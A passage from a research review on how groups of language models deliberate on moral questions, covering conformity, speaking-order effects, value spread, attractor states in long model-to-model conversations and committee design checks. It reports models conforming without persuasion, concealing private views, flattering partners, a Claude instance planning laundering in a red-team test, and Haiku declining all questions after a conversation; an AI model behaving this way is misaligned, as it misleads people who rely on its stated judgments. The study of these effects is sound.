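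The difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas is just as open to dispute. Suppose models answering alone rate direct harm as worse than indirect harm with the same result, as people usually do. Discussion raises acceptability ratings only for direct harm, so it would narrow the gap. A utilitarian would welcome this, because how the harm happens makes no difference to how many people survive. Many deontologists would object that killing someone with one's own hands is a different act from setting off a mechanism.

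Whichever view is right, testing one copy of a model would lead us to mispredict the group's verdict. The number of copies consulted isn't a moral reason for or against killing someone, so a change in the verdict needs some other justification, such as an argument that the single copy missed. We can't tell from the ratings whether the group found one.

### Who answers first

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was at fault. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Models could blame the poster, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

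The debates, first described under the title *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the simultaneous format, two models each gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The researchers told the models to make the correct verdict their first priority and not to change their answers merely to agree.

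The debate stopped as soon as the models agreed, so a model could revise its verdict only when the two had disagreed at first. In those debates, the models varied widely in how often they revised their verdicts.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Revised in those debates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 34% | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
| Claude and Gemini | about half | Claude about 70%, Gemini about 70% |
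| GPT and Gemini | 46% | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |

GPT changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, so when the two models initially disagreed and then reached agreement, they settled on GPT's original verdict at least 98% of the time. When GPT debated Claude, the figure was at least 87%. GPT was also the most lenient toward the authors. It blamed the other side in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Because GPT rarely revised its verdicts, the joint verdicts shifted toward leniency.

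The study had no control in which models reconsidered their verdicts without debating, so some of Claude's and Gemini's revisions may have come from answering a second time. Answering twice can't explain the effects of speaking order, because only the order differed between those runs.

#### Taking turns

In the turn-taking format, the second model read the first model's verdict before giving its own. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, compared with only 40% when GPT went first. GPT had rarely changed its verdict in the simultaneous debates, but when it went second, it usually adopted Claude's.

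Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate a language model's tendency to repeat its earlier verdict (inertia) from its tendency to adopt the others' verdicts (conformity). The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of choosing a verdict.

| | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this verdict in the last round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
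| Another model gave it in an earlier round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Another model gave it earlier in the same round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

These figures imply that if a model were otherwise equally likely to give either of two verdicts, GPT would choose the previous speaker's verdict about 90% of the time, Gemini 84% and Claude 51%. But once GPT has given its own verdict, it has the highest inertia of the three. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma kept its first answer much more often when it could see that answer. In a simultaneous debate, every model commits to a verdict before hearing from the others, whereas in a turn-taking debate only the first speaker does.

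In the first round, Claude and GPT agreed 40% of the time when Claude spoke second and 66% of the time in the simultaneous debates. If Claude ignores earlier speakers in the same round, the two rates should be the same, so something else about the turn-taking format, perhaps its instructions, must have changed the first verdicts.

When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order affected which verdict they agreed on. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the verdicts cleared the author. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The same models blamed different people for the same disputes depending on the speaking order, which has no obvious moral relevance.

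DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as reluctant to revise its verdicts as GPT and similarly lenient, but it tended to move slightly away from the verdicts it had just read. Llama 3.1 8B revised its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model, yet its debates failed to reach agreement 28% to 31% of the time, about twice as often as those of the larger Llama 3.1 70B. In about a fifth of its failed debates, it had changed its verdict without ever matching its partner's.

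#### Do shared values explain the agreement?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify up to five values in each explanation. GPT's explanations cited personal autonomy, boundaries and honesty more often, while Claude's and Gemini's put more emphasis on empathy and constructive dialogue. The researchers compared two explanations by dividing the number of values in common by the total number of distinct values across both. Two lists of five with three values in common would score 3/7, or 0.43.

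This similarity rose by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by 6% to 17% in those that stayed deadlocked. When Claude and Gemini switched to GPT's verdict, they often adopted GPT's language of personal liberty too.

This could mean that GPT's values persuaded them, or that they changed their verdicts first and then borrowed reasons to match. Batra and colleagues found that when Qwen changed its answer on moral trade-offs, the new answer was usually its leading option before it wrote any explanation. A further test by Sachdeva and van Nuenen also suggests that stated values can change without affecting much else. When they told the models to emphasize empathy, appeals to empathy rose by 20% to 40%, but the course of the debates hardly changed.

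Instructions about the aim of the debate had more effect. Telling models to value consensus as much as correctness made all of them revise their verdicts more often. The increase was largest for GPT, though it was still the least flexible. But agreement did not become more common, because the models often moved to new verdicts that still didn't match. Telling them to win the argument reduced both revisions and agreement.

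### Agreement that moves away from human preferences

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million human decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Participants chose whom the car should spare in dilemmas such as people versus animals or five pedestrians versus one passenger. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 dilemmas of this kind to five models from different developers: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek. The models voted privately, then debated for up to five rounds if they disagreed. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before debate and on 94.7% by the end.

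The researchers scored how strongly each feature affected the choice. For species, a score of 1 means always sparing humans, 0 means no preference, and -1 means always sparing animals. They then measured the distance between the models' score and the human score on each of nine features. The table shows six of these distances and the average of all nine.

| Feature | Distance, first votes | Distance, after debate |
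|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Number of lives | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Social status | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Obeying traffic law | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average of all nine | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Todorov and colleagues conclude that debate turned the models' graded preferences into simple rules such as "always save humans". People's score on species corresponds to sparing humans about 79% of the time. The models spared humans in 81% of their first votes and 98% of their verdicts after debate.

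But much of that change could have happened without debate. The comparison is between 5,000 individual votes and 1,000 joint verdicts, and combining votes makes a preference look stronger. Based on the five models' separate scores, a simple majority of their first votes would have spared humans about 97% of the time if the models voted independently, almost the same as after debate. Correlated votes would lower that figure, so debate may have added something. A fair test would compare the debated verdicts with a majority vote.

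Comparing each model's own votes before and after debate avoids this problem and shows a much smaller change. The models' average distance from human preferences rose from 0.28 to 0.31. All of the rise came from Qwen, which started much closer to human preferences than the others, at 0.11, and ended at 0.32. The other four models, on average, moved slightly closer to human preferences.

The models' verdicts clearly became less varied. Their scores on whether to spare humans or animals ranged from 0.14 to 1.00 before the debate and from 0.95 to 1.00 after it. A model's odds of changing its vote were about 27 times higher if it started in the minority. Qwen started in the minority most often and also changed its vote most often, in 34% of dilemmas. Grok changed its vote least often, in 10%.

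#### Whether closeness to people is the right standard

The human scores are averages of the choices people made alone on a website, and nobody knows how those people would have decided after a discussion. For this reason, Todorov and colleagues decline to call the verdicts models reached after debate morally worse.

Human players tended to spare people of higher social status, such as a doctor over a homeless person. The models' first votes showed almost exactly the same preference, and debate roughly halved it. Debate therefore moved the models further from human preferences, but many ethicists would call the change an improvement. Conversely, a group could move closer to average human opinion by adopting a common prejudice.

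The result on traffic law needs checking for a different reason. People favour sparing pedestrians who are crossing legally, but the models' scores have the opposite sign, which would mean that they preferred to spare jaywalkers. It seems at least as likely that a label was reversed in the analysis. Correcting such an error would bring the models much closer to people both before and after the debate, but the average distance would still grow by about the same amount.

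### Personas and the spread of values

Giving models different personas affects both their first verdicts and who wins the debate. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), Jiarui Liu, Yueqi Song and colleagues had models debate 131 dilemmas about personal relationships while playing personas that varied in age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality. Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Liberal personas and those open to new experience won and reached agreement more often. A persona may win because its views are close to the model's own leaning rather than because its arguments are better, which could also explain the mostly leftward drift in Coppolillo and colleagues' conversations.

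In a larger system, each member may read only a few of the others, so a value that one member expresses can reach the rest only through those links. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far this influence travels. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour for each of the 56 values in the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire. A separate model scored every answer from 0 (rejecting the value) to 10 (endorsing it).

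One model read answers from five others, some of which had prompts that made them endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. The researchers varied these answers and fitted a straight line,

y = βx̄ + c,

where x̄ is the average score of the answers that the model read and y is the score of its own answer. If β is 0.5, lowering the average by 4 points lowers the model's own score by 2. The slope compares the same model's responses to different inputs, so a general tendency to reconsider can't produce it.

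Averaged across values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. Gemma 3 27B also shifted the most on Keshmirian and colleagues' personal dilemmas, but the two measures rank the models differently overall, since Llama had the lowest β yet shifted more on the dilemmas than GPT-4.1 did. Susceptibility also varied by value. Qwen3-8B's answers about true friendship and self-discipline moved little, whereas its answers about preserving one's public image, being influential and detachment moved a lot.

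Varied answers had more influence than similar ones, even when their average score was about the same. Five different reasons for valuing detachment moved Qwen further than five versions of one reason, as persuasive arguments theory predicts for people.

Liu and colleagues then arranged models in layers of five, had each model read the outputs of the whole previous layer, and altered only the first layer. They compared values with a β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer passed on a fraction β of the change it received, 94%, 21% and 2% of the change would remain after three layers. The results broadly matched this pattern, with the change persisting for the most susceptible value and quickly fading for the least susceptible.

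This differs from the shift in Keshmirian and colleagues' groups. With β below 1, an outside change weakens at each step, so neither this process nor plain averaging can explain the rising ratings in the wartime discussion.

A model that reads many others gives each one less weight. Qwen3-8B had an average β of 0.56, so if it reads five neighbours and one of them moves by 10 points, its answer shifts by only about 1.1 points. Changes at a central member of the network, which many others read, affected the final output more than changes at the edge.

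In a chain, each model depends on a single predecessor, so other models don't dilute that predecessor's influence. In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues had one model plan a piece of writing, a second draft it and a third revise it. They told only the planner to favour either detachment or national security. That value reached the final text almost undiminished.

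## Where do long unsupervised conversations between models end up?

In Liu and colleagues' writing chain, each model wrote once and passed its text on. Two models in conversation keep responding to what the other has added, so a tendency too weak to notice in a single answer can build up.

Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures some feature of a message, such as how spiritual its language is. Each reply keeps a share r of the previous message's score and adds a small amount b of the model's own:

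x(t+1) = r·x(t) + b.

This is Liu and colleagues' straight line with the previous message as the only input. When r is below 1, the score settles at b/(1 − r). If b is 1 and r is 0.5, it settles at 2, which is too low to notice. If r is 0.95, it settles at 20, and the starting point hardly matters. After 60 messages, a conversation that began at 0 has risen to about 19, and one that began at 50 has fallen to about 21. Researchers borrow the term "attractor" from the mathematics of changing systems to describe an end state that the same model reaches repeatedly. If r is 1 or more, the score climbs until it reaches the top of the scale.

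### Copies of Claude and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes the company's tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies of Claude and gave them no task, only prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations Anthropic analyzed, an average of about 96 times in each.

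Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations in automated safety tests, where Claude had a task or a role. In one, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behavior. Claude began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with Buddhist phrases about emptiness.

When the copies of Claude could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the emoji and the silence. The later stages therefore show what Claude writes when it has to keep replying after a natural ending.

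### Does a small bias explain it?

Scott Alexander offers an explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten. He starts with an experiment in which ChatGPT copied a photograph, then copied its copy, and so on hundreds of times. The people in the picture gradually turned into grotesque caricatures of black people. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias toward adding diversity, which is almost invisible in one image but accumulates when each image is based on the last.

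On this account, Claude has a slight bias toward talking about consciousness and bliss. Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the model generalized from those traits to a character who is "kind of a hippie". The bias doesn't show when someone asks about flatworm genetics, because the question keeps the answer on that topic. In the equation, a user's question lowers r. The bias accumulates when the conversation has no outside subject.

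Later experiments support accumulation as the explanation better than they support Claude's character. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) paired copies of each of seven models and had them exchange 60 messages. The prompt told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another and could explore anything, and the conversation opened with "Hello!" Another model then assigned each conversation to one of six phases, the fifth being spiritual or meditative language and the sixth compressed symbols.

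Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these last phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. In one conversation, copies of Grok followed a lawsuit about a flood through one hearing after another. Copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a creation myth and then discussed how to lay it out as a PDF. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only with questionnaires, so their results don't show whether these newer models would reach the spiritual phase in conversation.

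Claude's particular character can't be the whole cause if conversations between models from three other developers end the same way and those between instances of one Claude model don't. The bias may come from text that many models were trained on. The prompt may also encourage it, since their own nature is an obvious subject for two models that are told they are AI agents and given no other task.

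Lopez-Sola and colleagues' results support Alexander's point about outside subjects. With the same prompt, all five DeepSeek conversations that opened with "Hello!" reached the spiritual phase, while none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did. This is a small sample from one model, and Anthropic's 13% figure shows that a task doesn't always keep a conversation from reaching that phase.

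#### Later versions of Claude

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with 200 conversations per model.

| Model | How conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ecstatic affirmations, infinity signs and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
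| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The subjects changed as well. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. A developer therefore can't assume that the next version of a model will have the same attractor.

Anthropic found no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues found them in Sonnet 4.5. The two teams used different prompts and definitions of a bliss ending. Anthropic looked for capital letters and celebratory symbols, while the other team also counted quiet, meditative writing. Sonnet 4.5's sample conversation ended with lines about gratitude and peaceful silence, which would fit only the second definition.

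In the newer endings, the models keep exchanging goodbyes, which doesn't look much like the behavior of a hippie. Each goodbye prompts another, and a model that has to answer every message can repeat the exchange indefinitely. Some end states may therefore depend as much on the lack of a way to stop as on the model's character.

Pairs of other models can repeat themselves while working on something practical. In one conversation quoted in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an online post about 30-turn conversations, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept improving a template for a "Growth Contract". Each asked the other for the details needed to fill it in, but neither had any.

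A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggests another cause, which is that long conversations become so unlike those used in training that the model slips back toward how it behaved before it was trained as an assistant. Early versions of Olmo, for example, often fell into repetition, but did so less as assistant training continued. This could explain why conversations become repetitive, but not why one model turns to engineering and another to meditation. A model also doesn't necessarily prefer the state it ends up in, which another commenter compares to eating every potato chip in the bowl when already full.

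### Which model pulls the other

When two different models talk, their end states can compete. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate one of 20 topics, including the death penalty, zoos and school uniforms, for 20 turns. One model was assigned to support and the other to oppose, each with a short case for its side in its instructions. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models.

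To compare conversations, Ko and Geiping converted each message into 384 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then subtracted the average for each topic, so that a debate about zoos and one about the death penalty could end in the same place. Conversations between copies of one model started near those of other models and moved toward a region typical of that model. Selected models returned to similar regions in repeated runs, and the regions also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend.

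These regions overlap more than the main statistic suggests. Ko and Geiping emphasize that every model has a separation score above 1, but the score can't be lower than 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's messages, and that distance already includes the spread. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, while the reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08. A more informative measure, which runs from -1 to 1, is 0.07 for grouping by model, which is small but more than chance would produce. So each model tends to drift in a typical direction, but its conversations vary a lot.

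Ko and Geiping measured a partner's pull by comparing where a model ended up in a mixed pair with where it ended up when talking to a copy of itself. A pull of 0 means the model got no closer to its partner's usual end region, and 1 means it went all the way there. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Haiku pulled all five of its partners more than they pulled it, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was negligible. On average, the final messages of a mixed pair were 24% closer together than the ones the same two models produced when talking to their own copies.

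GPT-4.1 nano's figure is less certain because it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. An erratic model would also get a positive score even if its partner had no influence on it, because its ending would differ by chance from the ending of its comparison run, and the calculation would count part of that difference as movement toward the partner. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 nano was one of the two models whose conversations varied most from run to run.

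The evidence for Haiku's influence is stronger because its partners' writing also changed. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and other models did this more when they debated with it. Anthropic independently found that half of Haiku 4.5's conversations with its own copies were mainly about the conversation itself. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead made their partners more flattering.

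### Friendlier language and separate positions

The conversations also became much less like debates. A separate model scored every message for several features, and the table compares the average scores at the beginning and end.

| Feature | First turns | Last turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous message (-1 to 1) | 0.279 | 0.688 |
| Rebuttal (0 to 1) | 0.157 | 0.061 |
| Building on the previous claim (0 to 1) | 0.156 | 0.354 |
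| Hedging (0 to 1) | 0.387 | 0.098 |
| Logic and evidence rather than feeling (-1 to 1) | 0.411 | -0.188 |

To check whether the supporter and the opposer ended up with the same view, Ko and Geiping asked each model after every turn to rate statements about the topic from 1 to 5. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral from either side, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. Its messages became more like its partner's in the 384-number comparison, but their positions stayed apart.

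When neither copy had a side to defend, each model settled at its own level of support. Grok was more supportive, and Haiku stayed below the midpoint. They didn't keep moving toward the extremes, so long conversation alone did not produce group polarization. The wording was a misleading guide to the models' positions, because hedging fell by three-quarters while several models became more neutral. They were expressing milder opinions in more confident language. The rising confidence in Prasad and Nguyen's debates was different, because it concerned the chance of winning.

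### Why it is hard to keep a conversation varied

Twenty turns may be too few for a group to run out of ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) therefore ran groups of three copies of the same model for 1,000 rounds. They did this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The groups had no topic, roles or goal. The researchers use "semantic collapse" to mean that a conversation explores a narrow range of meanings, and that separate conversations stay close to one another in meaning, even as the models keep using new words.

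The conversations moved away from their starting point at first and then levelled off. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.19 away from the first ten, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means no similarity. Another measure, which is higher when a conversation covers a wider and more even range of meanings, fell by 0.02 between the early and late rounds. On a similar version of that measure, Reddit discussions of matched topics scored 0.31 higher than the models' conversations. So the groups covered a narrow range of meanings from the beginning, and that range shrank only slightly, less than the word "collapse" suggests.

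Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the sampling temperature, allowed longer messages, removed the models' memory, asked explicitly for variety, combined different models, varied the group size from one to ten, and inserted random material every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of meanings within a conversation.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the average distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02, so the extra randomness produced new words without new ideas. When the researchers trained a model with rewards for varied output, its separate conversations became more different from one another, but only because each broke down into its own repeated nonsense.

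Excessive agreeableness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Kong and colleagues altered a model's internal activity, which cut its bias toward compliance by 58% but didn't make its conversations more varied. A single model repeatedly building on its own output levelled off much as a group did, so the pattern doesn't depend on having a partner.

The researchers suspect that repetition reinforces itself. In a small Llama model, they found internal components that match the current passage to a similar earlier one and make the words that followed it more likely to appear again. These components became modestly more active over the conversation. Across the conversations, words that were rare at the start tended to disappear while common ones survived. This would be a second source of drift, in addition to Alexander's, because a phrase that came up by chance could also become more common if the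 models repeated it early enough.

Most interventions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. None gave a group a lasting source of new information, such as data, experiments or people to talk to. The result therefore applies only to closed conversations, and groups of models might keep exploring if they had something outside themselves to examine.

Groups of different models didn't all drift the same way. The four models that Kong and colleagues compared all asked more questions as time went on, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved toward more collectivist language, while Phi-4 and the model listed as GPT-4-mini moved toward more individualist language. Someone who ran only one of these models might mistake its particular tendency for something that happens in any long discussion.

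### Leaving models with a philosophical question

A philosophical question does little to interrupt this process, because the models have few ways to check an answer. Several models also bring up consciousness without being asked, so a discussion of it may fall into a habitual pattern even more easily than a discussion of tax.

Models don't necessarily consider more objections when they talk for longer. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the rebuttal score fell by about 60% over 20 turns. The models may have settled some of the disputed points. But if they stopped objecting without settling them, the final position would depend mostly on the objections raised early, and more turns would make the discussion look more thorough without testing that position further.

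Repeating a conversation between models doesn't reveal whether they reached their conclusion through good arguments or because of an attractor. Suppose copies of one model discuss whether moral truths are relative, and all 20 conversations end with yes. Either explanation could account for this. Starting half of the conversations from the opposite view wouldn't settle it, because an attractor also draws in conversations from different starting points. Judging whether the conclusion deserves belief requires evaluating the arguments themselves.

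A change in topic or tone is weaker evidence of a changed view than a different answer to the same question. Two models could exchange blessings in Sanskrit and still give the same verdict on whether a particular lie was wrong. Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closer to measuring changes in view. They asked six models a fixed set of 42 questions about knowledge, morality and the nature of the world, both with no prior conversation and with a finished conversation in context. After a conversation, the models more often endorsed moral relativism, relative truth, determinism and the idea that nature is conscious, and less often endorsed mechanistic explanation.

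The opening prompt accounts for some of this, but the conversation changed more answers, and changed them further, than the prompt alone did. Models shifted toward moral relativism whether or not their conversation had ended in spiritual bliss. However, each model answered the questions ten times after a single conversation, so the repeats show how stable its answers were after that conversation, but not how it would have answered after a different one. A model may also have chosen answers to match the mood of the transcript. Asking again in a new session, with the arguments but without the rest of the transcript, would help to show whether the arguments or the mood changed its answers.

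After the conversations, models with room to improve also responded safely to more harmful requests, and the increase was larger after spiritual conversations. But most of the spiritual conversations came from different models than the others did, and harmful responses became less common after a DeepSeek conversation about arithmetic too, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the increase.

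The clearest change was in Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered all 42 questions without a conversation in its context and declined all 42 with one. Asked how political and economic systems distribute power, it replied that the conversation had established that it had no privileged access to the truth about its own nature, so it should not take a confident position. Unlike a change of tone, a stated reason can be examined, and this one is poor because being unsure whether it is conscious doesn't prevent a model from having a view about who holds power.

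## How should a committee of models be set up and read on value questions?

When a committee of models comes to agree on a value question, such as whether to favour a tax or accept harming one patient to save several, the agreement doesn't show what caused it. The members may have learned something, such as a consequence they had overlooked. They may also have conformed, or drifted toward a position that these models reach wherever they start. Any of these can produce a transcript in which members exchange reasons and end up agreeing. Nobody can check whether the new position is better, as a doctor often can when a committee changes its answer to a medical question.

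Even the usual measures of a good group member require knowing the right answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then told them what other models had supposedly answered. They measured resistance, which is how often a model kept a right answer when the others were unanimously wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it adopted the right answer when the others were unanimously right. A useful member scores high on both. On a value question, an observer can see whether a member kept or changed its position, but can't tell whether it was right to do so.

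### What discussion can add and what it can spoil

A vote only counts the opinions members already have. Suppose a city asks a committee whether to fine people who sleep in parks, and one member points out that those who can't pay may end up in jail. Members who thought the fine was a mild penalty now have a reason to reconsider, whatever moral theory they hold.

Discussion can also expose inconsistencies, which members can detect without knowing the right answer. A member might say that an adult may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons but not because of a fear of needles. If another member asks what the difference is, the first has to find one or change one of its verdicts. The question doesn't settle which verdict to change.

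A discussion also gives readers reasons they can assess, which a bare vote of four to two does not. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argue that debate is most valuable where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position, since voting often does as well on questions with a known answer. The experiments in which voting matched debate don't rule out this view. They scored only final answers, so a discussion that produced a good argument without changing the vote would have looked like wasted computation.

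The first argument against discussion is that models give way most on questions where they are least able to check the answer. This happened in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment and again in Hussain and Nielbo's. In the latter, when a group of four unanimously gave a wrong answer, models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for facts that a model can recall but can't work out. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, models conformed most in the subjects they were worst at (a correlation of -0.92 between accuracy and conformity).

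A committee member can seldom check the majority's answer to a moral question by deriving it. This experiment didn't test moral questions, but if the pattern holds for them, members will defer to the majority most readily on the questions where an outsider is least able to notice a mistake.

Telling the members to think for themselves is a poor remedy. Every instruction that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. On MMLU, the most effective published instruction raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Asking models to reason before answering raised both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. A committee told to be independent about euthanasia might therefore ignore good arguments as well as social pressure, and nobody could measure how much of each it ignored.

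These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because discussion is valuable mainly for the arguments it produces, while the objection concerns the votes members cast afterwards. A committee can record its verdicts before the discussion, then keep the arguments without treating the later votes as new support. Batra and colleagues found that models often settle on a new answer before writing any justification. This makes the later votes weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the arguments worse, since a reader can judge them on their merits whatever caused a model to write them.

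### Checks that need no answer key

Researchers can test for some causes of a changed verdict. The following checks cannot show that a verdict is morally right, but they can rule out some bad ways the committee might have reached it.

**Reconsidering alone.** The reflection control, in which members reconsider their answers alone, also works on value questions. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reconsidering alone turned 130 wrong majority verdicts into right ones and 75 right ones into wrong ones. If a committee's verdict on a value question moves as far under reflection as under discussion, there is no sign that the discussion moved it. A larger movement under discussion shows that the members influenced each other, though the cause could be either their arguments or how many members held a view.

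**Other speaking orders and protocols.** In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one take turns speaking for four rounds. They looked at questions where the two models had disagreed when answering alone and the group had adopted one of their answers. On these, the group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The tests were all multiple-choice, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that speaking order affected moral verdicts too.

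Six members can speak in 720 orders, but six runs are enough for each to speak first once. Another run, with everyone answering at once, would test whether taking turns affects the verdict. If the verdict changes with the order, the committee has no settled verdict to report. Even if it stays the same in every order, it may reflect a leaning that all the members share.

Replacing one model family with another shows whether the committee's verdict depends on which models are members. If the verdict changes, someone has to justify the choice of members before using the verdict. If it stays the same, the models may have found the same good reason, or they may share a bias, since errors and political leanings are correlated across families.

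**Starting from opposite sides.** To test whether the initial majority decides the outcome, a researcher can draw many private answers from the same models and assemble two groups, one with a majority in favour and one with a majority against. This is better than assigning views, because a model may defend an assigned position differently from its own. If each group ends up unanimous for the side its majority started on, the majority probably decided the outcome. If both groups end up on the same side, the majority didn't decide it, but a shared leaning could produce that result as easily as a strong argument, as with the attractors in long conversations.

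To test whether models switch sides because of the arguments or because of group pressure, a researcher can collect the reasons for both sides and remove the names, the vote counts and any mention of which models switched. New copies of the models then read these reasons, and half of the copies also see how many committee members held each view. If the copies switch only when they see the count, they are conforming.

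The number of peers who disagree with a model can by itself have a large effect on its answer. Hussain and Nielbo found that one wrong peer who gave no reason reversed 11.2% of right MMLU answers, and four such peers reversed 22.8%. The figure for four peers rose only to 24.9% when they added a one-line reason, and it fell to 18.6% when they expressed great certainty. Longer arguments might do more, but a test can't measure the force of the reasons if the model can still see how many peers disagree.

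If a model switches its answer without seeing the count, the text persuaded it, but the argument may still be bad. In the 487 cases where Hao and colleagues' copies switched only after reading the others' reasoning, the switch corrected a mistake in 146, abandoned a right answer in 166, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 175. On a value question, somebody has to read the persuasive argument to judge whether it is sound.

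### Choosing the rules

Researchers have tested most of the rules a committee could adopt on questions with known answers, and few of them on questions of value.

| Choice | Tested on factual tasks? | Tested on value questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Private ballots before discussion | Yes | Mostly as a baseline, not as a remedy |
| Voting or consensus | Yes | No |
| Fewer rounds | Yes | Effects on agreement only |
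| Different model families | Yes | Yes, with mixed results |
| Regulating who hears whom | Yes | No |
| Declared ethical premises | No | A few philosophical questions |

#### Private ballots

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for voting before discussion. After a team of models had failed at a task, its members voted privately on which part of the system was at fault. They did best when each wrote its own assessment and then voted without seeing the others'. This version beat a single outside evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test. When members shared their assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same part, which was often not at fault, and questioning each other didn't correct the error.

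Members voted privately in every version, so secrecy alone did not protect their independence. When they vote matters more, because a secret vote after a discussion can't show what members thought before it.

Public statements can also hide disagreement. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four-fifths of the members of each simulated group had a private belief opposed to a policy and were told to share their thoughts "while fitting in". They publicly conformed at rates of about 55% to 65%. Because the instruction encouraged conformity, the result is weak evidence of how often models conceal a view unprompted. But developers often tell models to be cooperative, and a committee with such instructions needs a ballot in which members can't see one another's votes.

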